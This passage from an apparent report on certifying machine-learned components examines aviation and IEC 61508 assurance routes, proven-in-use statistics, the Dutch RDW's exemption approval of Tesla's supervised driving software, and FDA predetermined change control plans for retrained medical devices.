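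Lee and colleagues also point out that a supplier may update a model outside the system owner's control. Such an update would undermine a safety case that describes a fixed configuration, much as Kingspan's change of formula undermined certificates that cited its 2005 test. A factory that rented its camera model over the internet would need a contract that forbade unannounced updates.

### Aircraft

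Aviation sets numerical limits on dangerous failures, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and also assigns software a development assurance level, which determines how rigorous its development must be. The levels run from A, for the most critical software, to E, for software with no effect on safety. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities, so engineers apply the numerical limits only to hardware.

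Pai expects aviation rules to require numerical limits for learned components as well. These components would then have to meet both kinds of requirement, while ordinary software has to meet only one. The difference is partly justified because learned components lack traceability.

A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has been working on the problem since 2019. In a presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the committee's draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development that month.

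The draft covers models that developers train before installation. EUROCAE plans a separate report, with a target date of June 2027, on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A retrained model would count as a modified design, and the applicant would have to repeat the affected assurance work before installing it.

According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration have so far issued only initial guidance on learned components. EASA wants applicants to estimate how well a model will perform on new inputs and to show that it is stable in all the conditions it will operate in. Researchers have fitted a few learned components, such as one that recognises runway signs, into existing development processes at up to level C. For levels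 A and B, existing testing methods are not enough.

Christensen and colleagues studied a use of neural networks that avoids most of these difficulties. A new collision-avoidance system relies on tables that list the right advice for each encounter between two aircraft, but the tables are too large for current aircraft computers. A neural network can compress them, though it gets some entries wrong. The researchers checked the network against every entry in two simplified tables and put the correct advice for the entries it got wrong in a small correction table, which the system consults first. They call the combination a Safety Net. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97 percent of the entries. For horizontal manoeuvres, the network and correction table together were almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the original table.

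Retraining poses little risk here, because developers can compare the new network with the whole table again and write a new list of corrections. An authority could approve the comparison procedure and accept each new version that passes it. However, the check covers only the points in the table, so flight conditions between two points need a separate argument. The press camera has no such table, because nobody can list every possible photograph of a hand with the right answer for each.

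### Which standards require a frozen model

TR 5469 sets the strictest rule, allowing AI at usage levels A1 to C to learn only during development. The press camera, for example, would not be allowed to learn from workers' hands while guarding them. AI may continue to learn in use only at level D, where it cannot affect the safety function. TR 5469 is a technical report, so this rule is guidance, but the third edition of IEC 61508 takes its classes from TR 5469.

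TR 5469 discusses retraining as a remedy for data shift, which it calls drift, and advises developers to plan the update procedure from the earliest stages of design. They have to know when it is safe to install an update and how to detect a failed one. The draft aviation standard also assumes training before installation. Neither document explains how much of an old approval a retrained version can keep.

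### Exceptions in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 lets a developer use a technique that its tables mark "not recommended" if the developer explains why during safety planning and the assessor agrees. This resembles the alternative-materials clause in that someone with authority can approve an exception. But the developer has to justify the technique, and the assessor has no separate list of properties, such as strength and durability, on which to compare the result.

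Another route in IEC 61508, "assessment of non-compliant development", is for existing software whose developers did not follow the standard, such as an operating system that a company wants to reuse. The company must document what the software has to do in its new application and how it was designed. It must also provide evidence that all parts of the design and code have been systematically tested and reviewed, and that the system guards against credible failures. The assessor decides whether this is sufficient.

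A camera developer could supply the requirements, training records and test results, but the review of all parts is an obstacle. An engineer can find a mistake by reading someone else's code, but reading a few million parameters would not reveal that the camera misses grey gloves.

### Aviation's alternative methods and findings of equivalent safety

DO-178C, the software document for aircraft, has a section on alternative methods. The applicant describes the proposed method in a plan, explains which DO-178C objectives it will satisfy, and seeks the certification authority's agreement early. The examples include testing every possible input and using a record of successful service. The Safety Net's comparison with a complete table is close to testing every input, though Christensen and colleagues present it as a way to meet EASA's guidance for AI.

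A finding of equivalent safety applies at a higher level, when a design does not literally comply with an airworthiness regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration can still certify the aircraft if other features compensate and provide an equivalent level of safety. EASA has a similar power. The applicant identifies the regulation, describes the compensating features and supplies supporting analysis or tests. The authority then decides for that particular design. If no suitable regulation exists because a feature is new, the authority can write special conditions for it.

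A finding of equivalent safety is the closest route in these standards to the alternative-materials clause, because the authority compares the safety of the design with what the regulation would have achieved. It would help less with a learned component than the wording suggests, because the main obstacle is usually the method of showing compliance rather than the regulation. The regulation may require only that a failure be sufficiently improbable, and the finding would not provide a way to measure how often the model fails.

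A search found no public example of a learned component that had entered service through any of these routes, in aviation or under IEC 61508. Assessments under IEC 61508 are often confidential, so unpublished cases may exist.

### Proven in use

IEC 61508 also accepts some existing components as "proven in use". The component must have a clearly limited function and a documented operating history in a specific configuration. The earlier conditions of use must match the new ones, or be close enough that the developer can account for the differences. The developer presents the history and the assessor decides whether it supports the required SIL.

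TR 5469 describes extending this kind of statistical reasoning to AI as relatively novel. Part 7 of IEC 61508, which explains the techniques, has an annex on the statistics. IEC has revised it for the third edition, with new explanations and examples. The basic calculation is short enough to do by hand.

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, and each trial is independent of the others. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a component has just passed n trials and this probability is 5 percent or less, an evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure probability is below p. The required number of trials is

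n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For p = 0.001, the evaluator needs 2,995 trials without a failure. For a component that runs continuously, the required number of hours without a failure is about 3 divided by the target failure rate per hour, so showing a rate below one per million hours takes about 3 million hours. One failure during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

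Under the hourly limits in the SIL table, a developer would need 300,000 failure-free hours to show SIL 1, 3 million for SIL 2, 30 million for SIL 3 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand presses running day and night would take 12.5 days to accumulate the hours for SIL 1, 125 days for SIL 2 and more than three years for SIL 3. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ would require 3 billion hours.

The calculation assumes that the component and the conditions stay the same, that the trials are independent, and that someone notices every failure. If the camera misses a hand but the worker pulls it back in time, the record may show another hour without a failure.

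### What retraining and data shift do to the count

A frozen model gives the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same input, so it can seem odd to speak of its failure probability. Pai resolves this by placing the chance in the inputs:

Probability of failure = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if model f answers x incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs. The sum is R(f, P) from the first section, written out.

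Retraining changes the camera's pattern of errors, so the old version's failure-free hours don't count toward the new one. If the developers retrained the camera every month, a thousand presses would accumulate about 720,000 hours between releases. That would be enough for SIL 1 but less than a quarter of what SIL 2 requires.

When the input data shift, a model still fails on the same kinds of input but may encounter them more or less often. Suppose the camera always misses hands in grey gloves, and one hand in a million wears them. The camera could then pass 100,000 trials without a failure. If the factory switches to grey gloves, the camera will miss nearly every hand, though its earlier record will still be accurate for the old gloves. The same applies when a developer uses hours recorded in one factory to support an installation in another with different lighting. Under TR 5469, statistical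 evidence likewise depends on the test data being sufficiently similar to the data in use.

TR 5469 also suggests including more of the rare but dangerous situations in the data. This is a good way to find errors, but the test set no longer has the same mix of inputs as in the factory. Developers have to correct for the difference before using the result as a failure rate.

A failure of independence is harder to notice. Pai gives the example of a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs as an aircraft taxis. Its probability of missing a sign must not exceed 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The system examines a sequence of 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them.

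The press camera could use the same idea and stop the press if any of 12 photographs shows a hand. But the photographs all show the same hand in the same glove under the same lamp, so if the camera misses the hand in the first, it will probably miss it in the others. The chance of missing all 12 is therefore far higher than 0.004¹², or about 2 × 10⁻²⁹, which is what a miss rate of 0.4 percent per photograph would give if the errors were independent. An evaluator should count the 12 photographs as one trial. For the same reason, a thousand hours with one worker and one type of glove are weaker evidence than a thousand hours spread over many workers and factories.

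To protect workers while the operating hours accumulate, a developer can run the new version alongside a light curtain that controls the press, and record each hand that the curtain detects and the camera misses. This also catches failures that nobody would otherwise report. The hours count as evidence only for the version that was running, unless a comparison with its successor shows how much carries over.

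## Tesla's driving software under Europe's exemption for new technology

Unlike aviation and factory machinery, European road vehicles have a public example. On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved a learned component from Tesla that steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver supervises. The software could not meet the existing rules, so RDW used an equivalence clause in EU law, Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858.

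Tesla called the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, and renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but the car is not self-driving. They remain responsible for it and must watch the road, ready to take over immediately.

### Articles 39 and 40

In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval before a new design can go on the road. Type approval is an authority's certificate that a vehicle or part of that design meets the rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, for whole vehicles and for parts such as driver assistance systems.

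Article 39 covers new technology that is incompatible with one or more of the regulations a vehicle normally has to meet. *ADAS L2 developments*, a set of slides from RDW (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), quotes its conditions. The manufacturer must state why the technology is incompatible. It must also describe the effects on safety and the environment, and the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level" of protection to what the waived requirements would have provided. It must then prove the equivalence with test descriptions and results. If the manufacturer meets all these conditions, the authority has to grant the approval.

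The alternative-materials clause in the International Building Code works in much the same way as Article 39, and both oblige the authority to approve an application that meets the conditions. But a carmaker has to show that the existing rules don't fit its technology, whereas a builder can propose an alternative without explaining why a conventional material would be unsuitable. Article 39 also lists fewer properties to compare and omits durability, which the building clause lists separately.

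An Article 39 approval is at first provisional and valid only in the country that granted it. Other member states can choose to recognise it, much as one city can accept an evaluation report that another refuses. To make it valid throughout the EU, the national authority applies to the European Commission, and the member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. The vote passes with the support of 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. It can oblige a reluctant state to admit the product, and the building clause has no equivalent.

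If the Commission authorises the approval, Article 40 requires it to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. The alternative-materials clause in building codes does not require anyone to update the code. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), expects the Commission's adaptation to take around two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology without an exemption.

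Other carmakers used this route before Tesla. Ford obtained an approval under Article 39 for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. BMW has an approval for hands-off motorway driving combined with automated lane changes. Traficom notes that legislation already allows hands-off systems on motorways. Tesla's case was new because it involved hands-off driving on ordinary roads and in cities, by a single learned model.

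### Why the software could not meet UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 sets the requirements for driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. A traditional system has separate parts that sense the surroundings, plan a path and operate the controls. Engineers can write a limit into the planning part and test whether it holds. In Tesla's "end-to-end" system, one large learned model turns sensor data into control signals.

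Gouweleeuw and Mostert give two reasons why such a system may fail to meet the regulation. One is that engineers sometimes have no practical way to impose fixed limits on it. For example, the regulation caps sideways acceleration in bends, but a model that learned to drive from examples has no line of code where an engineer could enter the cap.

The other reason is that traditional tests depend on a car doing the same thing each time the laboratory repeats a manoeuvre. Even a car with a frozen model may behave differently from run to run, because the camera images are never identical. The light changes, or the car starts a few centimetres to the left. A single pass is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a traditional system, and the authority needs many runs and a statistical argument.

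Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of its evidence, lists five exemptions the company requested. The table's comparisons are with Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

| Subject | What Tesla asked for | Some of its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | The car may start manoeuvres itself and need not ask for hands on the wheel, if it can watch the driver | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes (North America) |
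| Other roads | The same | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes (North America) |
| Inattentive drivers | The car may start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention | A warning came shortly before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes (North America) |
| Bends | The car may exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | 55–75% fewer hard-cornering events (North America and Europe) |
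| Speed | The car may sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic | At or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98% of high-speed cases (Europe) |

Only part of this list follows from the use of a learned model. A car can prompt its driver to hold the wheel whatever kind of software is steering, and ordinary code placed after the model can cap the speed. Tesla also argues that the regulation makes such systems less useful and comfortable, which discourages people from adopting them and so making roads safer. That may be true, but it is an argument for changing the regulation. Article 39 is for technology that cannot comply, so an authority has to distinguish it from technology that could comply but would sell better if it were exempt.

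The evidence on inattentive drivers is weaker than it looks. Of 513 million lane changes, 2.5 percent, or about 13 million, happened within seven seconds of a warning. That percentage shows that such lane changes were uncommon, but it does not measure how dangerous they were. Tesla also collected these figures with its North American driver-monitoring system.

### RDW's review

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. According to the slides, it first audited how Tesla manages safety across the organisation. It then assessed the safety concept and the simulation tools, tested cars on a track and on public roads, and reviewed the safety concept again before deciding.

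RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after questions in the Dutch parliament in June 2026, reports that RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and roads, including busy city streets, and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km that test vehicles had driven in Europe with FSD Supervised. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

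For the comparison group, RDW used data from the most recent Tesla models without FSD Supervised that complied with European safety rules. This is better than a comparison with the average car, because newer cars crash less for reasons unrelated to the software. But RDW does not specify whether people drove these cars by hand or with an assistance system that met Regulation 171. Under Article 39, the relevant comparison is with the protection that the waived requirements provide, such as a rule that keeps the driver's hands on the wheel, and two cars of the same model can differ in that protection.

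Tesla's dashboard shows how difficult the comparison is even with plenty of data. The company reports that in North America, cars using FSD Supervised had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. Tesla acknowledges that these figures do not control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may use the system when driving is easy and take over when it gets harder, which alone would lower the system's collision rate.

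RDW states that the North American and European versions are not comparable. The figures based on the most miles therefore describe different software on different roads. In the notation used earlier, they estimate R(f₁, P₁), whereas the approval concerns R(f₀, P₀).

Tesla has much less data from Europe, where the exemption applies. In 793,000 miles (about 1.3 million km) across eight countries, the company recorded no collisions caused by the system's performance. By the rule of three from the previous section, the rate of such collisions is below about one per 425,000 km, with 95 percent confidence. The drivers were employees whom Tesla had trained to intervene as little as possible, which the company argues reveals the software's true performance. But they were still professional test drivers, while the comparison group consisted of ordinary customers.

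Automatic emergency braking happens more often than collisions, so it is a finer measure. On European motorways, main roads and busier urban streets, the test cars triggered it far less often than customers did when driving by hand. On small local roads, the test cars triggered it 37 times in 54,000 miles, or 683 times per million miles, compared with 654 for customers. The 95 percent interval for the test cars runs from 481 to 941, or from 26 percent below the customers' rate to 44 percent above it. That range is too wide to show either that the system is less safe on local roads or that it is equivalent. To establish equivalence, somebody has to decide in advance how much worse a rate is acceptable, and then collect enough data to rule out anything beyond that.

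Tesla partly attributes the uncertainty to a mixture of software versions, including a change from version 13 to version 14 around October 2025. The average therefore covers several models, and an improvement in one could hide a regression in another. These braking data end in October 2025. RDW approved version 2026.3.6 the following April, according to The Next Web (2026). RDW's own 1.8 million km may have included later versions, but RDW gives no breakdown by version.

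### 24 million kilometres after approval

A manufacturer with this kind of approval must report safety-critical incidents and submit a performance report at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026). For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly, and it can investigate or impose measures if the data raise concerns. ICC-ES gets no regular record of how building products perform after installation. Monthly reports could reveal data shift, for example if incidents rose during the first icy week of winter even though the software had not changed.

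In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands since its approval, "without any relevant incidents". If the conditions of the zero-failure calculation hold, the rate of relevant incidents is below one per 8 million km, with 95 percent confidence.

RDW did not define "relevant", and the meaning of the result depends on that definition. Tesla's test cars in Europe triggered automatic emergency braking 69 times in about 1.5 million km. At that rate, there would be roughly 1,100 such events in 24 million km, so RDW's count almost certainly excludes them. The count might include every crash, or only serious crashes that RDW attributes to the software.

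If RDW counts only the most serious crashes, 24 million km is not much driving. Suppose ordinary drivers have one fatal crash per 200 million km (a round number for illustration). To show that the system does no worse, the cars would have to cover 600 million km without a fatal crash, 25 times the distance reported in June. Tesla would also have to keep the same software version on the road for the whole distance.

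The record also covers the software and the driver together. If the car heads for a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel, the kilometre counts as safe. That is a reasonable measure for a supervised system, since the law admits the two together. Traficom calls monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's primary means of managing risk. But the result would no longer apply if drivers became less attentive.

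The cars averaged about 600 km each, within the first three months after approval. That is too little to show what drivers do after a year of uneventful trips, and it includes no winter driving. The driver has the same role here as the press camera's light curtain. The number of times drivers had to take over, and the circumstances, would reveal more about the software, but RDW has not published a count.

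### The dispute over the evidence

Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (June 2026) reports that Tesla sent RDW a letter in November 2024 that linked to the company's own safety report and included the claim that more use of Full Self-Driving led to safer roads. Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla manager sent Swedish regulators slides with the claim that cars using the system travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver.

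Reuters found that Tesla had counted crashes of its own cars only if an airbag went off, but compared them with an American crash rate that included much milder accidents. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla, which makes the two harder to compare. On another slide, Tesla claimed that the system could have saved 32,000 lives. Researchers told Reuters that this estimate assumed Teslas had replaced every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles.

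RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and performs its own tests. It did not tell Reuters whether it had assessed the American figures, and Tesla did not respond to questions. The dashboard's comparison is more careful than the one in the slides, since it compares Teslas with other Teslas and counts the same kinds of event in both groups. But a flawed figure can still influence countries that did not do their own tests. A Greek regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" to explain the country's plan to approve the system, and the ministry would not tell Reuters whether the data were Tesla's.

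In August, Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* described emails the news agency had obtained through a public-records request. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would never release a certain document and said Tesla could not supply more information until this was clear. RDW answered that manufacturers can always ask for an exemption from disclosure. It told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and had not withheld anything at Tesla's request.

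Tesla also applied public pressure, posting a call to action on X in November 2025 that mentioned RDW. RDW replied that they had agreed on a schedule for Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, but that it did not yet know whether the schedule would hold. RDW did not decide until April, so the campaign evidently did not get Tesla a decision on the planned date.

Reuters noticed that RDW's own claim had also changed, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June. The June wording matches what Article 39 requires. RDW has published no results that would let anyone check either claim.

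The Norwegian road authority has seen some of the Dutch data. It told Reuters that the data differ from what Tesla publishes, and told drivers by email that Tesla's statistics make the cars look safer. This supports RDW's statement that it did not simply accept the company's figures. Norway, Germany and Denmark would not release the data either.

Trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding all details of RDW's tests. RDW could publish how many of its 1,000 runs the system failed, and in what kinds of situation, without revealing how the model works. Tesla itself publishes similar figures, such as a pass rate of 98.9 percent in 6,974 tests at roundabouts in European cities, or about 77 failures. An American evaluation report must at least name its criteria, but nobody outside the authorities knows what score would have made RDW refuse approval.

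The slides also recommend early and close collaboration between the manufacturer, the authority and the technical service, the body that carries out tests. This may be unavoidable with a new technology, because only the manufacturer understands the product. But the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that certifiers had compromised their independence by working in a similarly close way with manufacturers. Publishing the results would let outsiders judge whether RDW remained independent of Tesla.

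The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for public evidence that the system makes roads safer than the emergency braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. It cited American research that found no convincing evidence of such a benefit from assisted driving. It also asked how the car can tell that a driver's hands are free, whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would rely on the system too much after weeks or months.

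RDW explained some of this in June, describing the comparison group, the monthly reports, and the kinds of road and weather in the tests. Its explanation doesn't cover how well the car detects a phone in the driver's hand, or how drivers behave after months of use.

ETSC also asked about two American investigations, one into cars that ran red lights and the other into cars that failed to warn drivers when camera visibility was poor. RDW's position that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable partly answers this, since a fault in one may be absent from the other. But if the versions are not comparable, billions of kilometres driven on American roads are also poor evidence that the European version is safe.

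On 12 June, ETSC (2026) wrote to the transport ministers of member states that had not yet accepted the approval, asking them to wait for published evidence. It also asked who would investigate a crash, because Europe has no counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board. ETSC wants investigators to treat such crashes more like aircraft accidents, since a fault in the software affects every car that runs it. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for countries that adopt the approval. RDW answered that if a situation arose in one of those countries, it would contact the authorities there to discuss it, which left open who would do the routine analysis.

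Traficom's assessment was more favourable. It found that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations. Its doubts were about Finnish conditions. The system can overtake on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view, and Tesla warns in its manual that the system does not work optimally on very winding roads. If the car slips on ice, a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first take hold of it, and it may already be turning. Traficom also examined how RDW had taken wear into account, since Tesla's maintenance programme has no regular inspections. Because a Dutch approval is evidence about Dutch roads, a country with different roads has reason to ask for more evidence before recognising it.

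### The speed margin and the rule for updates

The function that drew the most opposition let drivers set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 percent, so up to 75 km/h where the limit was 50. This function did not depend on learning. Tesla argued that drivers need some flexibility when the car misreads a sign, and that a car travelling exactly at the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Traficom accepted that the margin had this use but noted that it also let drivers speed deliberately. In September, ETSC (2026) asked the Commission and the member states to reject this function and a related one, arguing that the margin broke both UN and EU rules.

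Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* reports that the German transport ministry offered a compromise, agreeing to support the system across the EU with a margin of at most 10 percent. In the same talks, Tesla offered the new name to make it clearer that the driver remains responsible.

Tesla then asked RDW to approve the changes, and RDW did so on 3 November. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes them in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). The maximum margin fell from 50 to 10 percent, so the car could now go up to 55 km/h on the same street. The margin returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed functions are off by default. Tesla sends the update to cars over the air. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that RDW approved further limits on 16 November, including a requirement that drivers keep their hands on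 the wheel above 130 km/h.

RDW assessed the effects of the November changes and concluded that the new margin would not harm the way the system works or the car drives, or have unexpected consequences. It considered the conditions of the original approval still met, so it did not amend the certificate. It then informed the nine other member states that had adopted the approval. Tesla had to go to the authority before releasing the change, whereas Kingspan sold its new insulation board for years on the basis of the old board's test.

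A search found no published rule on which updates need a new or amended approval. Gouweleeuw and Mostert include assessing how software updates affect the exemptions among the tasks after approval, but they give no threshold. The November case suggests that an update can go ahead under the old certificate if RDW finds that the original conditions still hold. RDW makes that decision when the manufacturer asks, whereas medical device regulators can authorise some changes in advance.

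A lower speed margin is easy to assess, because an engineer can understand the effect of a new maximum, and this one makes the car more cautious. Retraining is harder to assess, because it can change how the car behaves at any junction. The day before the Dutch approval, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a version 15 with ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. If RDW gave every new model another 18-month review, European drivers would always have old software with known faults. But if RDW only checked that the certificate's conditions still applied, a model that nobody had compared with its predecessor could reach every car within days.

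Some of the original evidence could carry over to a new driving model. The audit of Tesla's organisation concerns how the company develops and checks software, so it would remain useful as long as those practices stayed the same. RDW could also reuse its test routes to compare the old and new versions. Without such a comparison, neither the 24 million km nor the other states' decisions could carry over. Those states recognised a system that RDW had described to them, and in November they were notified of a change but not asked to consent to it. Few would object to a lower speed margin, but some might want a say before RDW accepted a new driving model.

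### The member states' vote

As of 6 December 2026, the member states had not voted. Traficom had expected a vote in October, but the committee discussed the application at two meetings without voting on it. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. The draft agenda for that meeting is the first to mention a possible vote.

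Support has grown since the summer. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised the Dutch approval by mid-June, and in October Latvia became the tenth country, counting the Netherlands, with a national approval. Sweden warned in June that it might oppose the system because of the speed margin. In July, the French transport minister said that France would not approve the system in its current form, citing speeding and weak driver monitoring. On 4 December, after the November changes, Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reported that France would vote in favour.

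Tesla needs at least 15 of the 27 states. Prior (2026), writing in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, counted 12 in late November, after Italy declared its support. France would bring that count to 13, although declarations of support are not votes. The population requirement looks easier to meet, since Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's inhabitants.

According to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission still wants safety-related changes before it authorises the approval. The states may therefore vote on a system that differs from both the one RDW tested and the one Dutch drivers used for those 24 million km.

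## Medical devices whose retraining is approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. To get updates authorised in advance, a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer may make later and the tests each changed version must pass.

### Substantial equivalence and the De Novo route

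US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes three main routes to market: premarket notification, De Novo classification and premarket approval. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the manufacturer to prove that the device itself is safe and effective. Many low-risk devices need no review before sale.

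Premarket notification, usually called 510(k), is the most common route. The manufacturer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The first predicates were devices sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress enacted the Medical Device Amendments. FDA checks that the two devices have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

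Under the alternative-materials clause, building officials compare a product with what the code prescribes, whereas under 510(k), FDA compares a device with another device, called the predicate. A brick wall with a two-hour fire rating sets the same standard every year, but the predicate can be last year's device, which FDA may have cleared because it resembled one from the year before.

FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) sets out the procedure for new kinds of devices that have no predicate and pose low or moderate risk. A manufacturer can apply directly, or after FDA has found the device not substantially equivalent to anything on sale. If FDA grants the request, it puts the device in class I or II and can write special controls for that type of device, such as required tests and warnings. Later devices can use the new one as a predicate.

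FDA's regulation requires a new clearance when a manufacturer makes a major change to the intended use of a 510(k) device, or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Examples of the second kind are changes in design, material, chemical composition and manufacturing process, and Kingspan's changes to the K15 insulation board would have come under several of these. A manufacturer of software that learns from data could therefore face a new review each time retraining significantly changed the device's performance.

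### Approval of versions that do not exist yet

Congress created an exception in December 2022 by adding section 515C (*§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with an authorised plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak device authorised by promising to retrain it. A device cleared under 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after a change.

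With a plan, FDA approves both the first version of a device and a bounded procedure for producing others. In the notation used earlier, it reviews and approves f₀, then accepts a later version f₁ without review if f₁ results from a listed change and passes the agreed tests. The building clause has no counterpart to this procedure. An evaluation report covers a product as the laboratory tested it, and the holder has to return to the evaluator when the product changes.

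The nearest equivalent in building codes is the analysis that extends a fire test to similar walls, but an official still has to approve each analysis. Under a plan, the manufacturer runs the tests, decides whether the new version passed and keeps the results in its own records. FDA can take legal action if the manufacturer breaks the plan, but it does not check each version before release. This arrangement would have been risky with a company like Kingspan, where a manager signed off the fire assessment of the new board more than a year after sales began.

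### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what manufacturers of AI devices should put in each of a plan's three parts. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept the same three parts. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type, accepting images from additional scanners, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every user will get the same version.

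The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four subjects.

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the developers. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.
- **Retraining.** The protocol identifies the parts of the model that may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data or evidence of data shift.
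- **Performance tests.** The manufacturer fixes the measures, statistical methods and pass marks in advance. If a version fails and the cause lies in the planned change, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version.
- **Updates.** The manufacturer describes how it will install new versions, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the results. FDA also asks whether it has a plan to restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

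FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Suppose a plan allowed a version to detect up to 3 percentage points fewer cases than its predecessor (an invented margin). If the original detected 90 percent, the fifth update could detect only 75 percent, even though every update had passed. In general, a comparison with the predecessor alone allows

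sₖ ≥ s₀ − kδ

where s₀ is the original detection rate, sₖ is the rate after k updates and δ is the margin. Comparing every version with the original as well replaces kδ with δ, so the fifth update would still have to detect 87 percent.

The third part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This matters for retraining because two changes that are harmless separately may cause harm together.

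### Changes outside a plan

FDA's guidance includes invented examples of changes that a plan would and would not cover.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for patients who become unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms without missing many more cases | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Use with two more smartphones that meet the camera specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
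| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different method of deciding the right answers |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of air around a collapsed lung |

In the first example, the manufacturer retrains the model to better detect unstable patients and finds that the model can now also predict instability. The plan does not allow the manufacturer to claim this new ability for the device, because FDA never reviewed a test for it. The ventilator example shows that the plan does not cover even a listed change if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal, and FDA can seek to have it seized.

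The guidance also covers devices that keep learning in use and install their own updates. FDA "will consider" plans for these devices but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the automatic updates can change. The guidance also allows for devices that adapt separately to each hospital. If 200 hospitals used such a device, there could soon be 200 different models, and testing one would provide little evidence about the others. The technical report TR 5469 is stricter and would not allow learning in use in any safety function. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, manufacturers generally sell frozen models and make any changes in a controlled way.

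### Fibresolve and its plan

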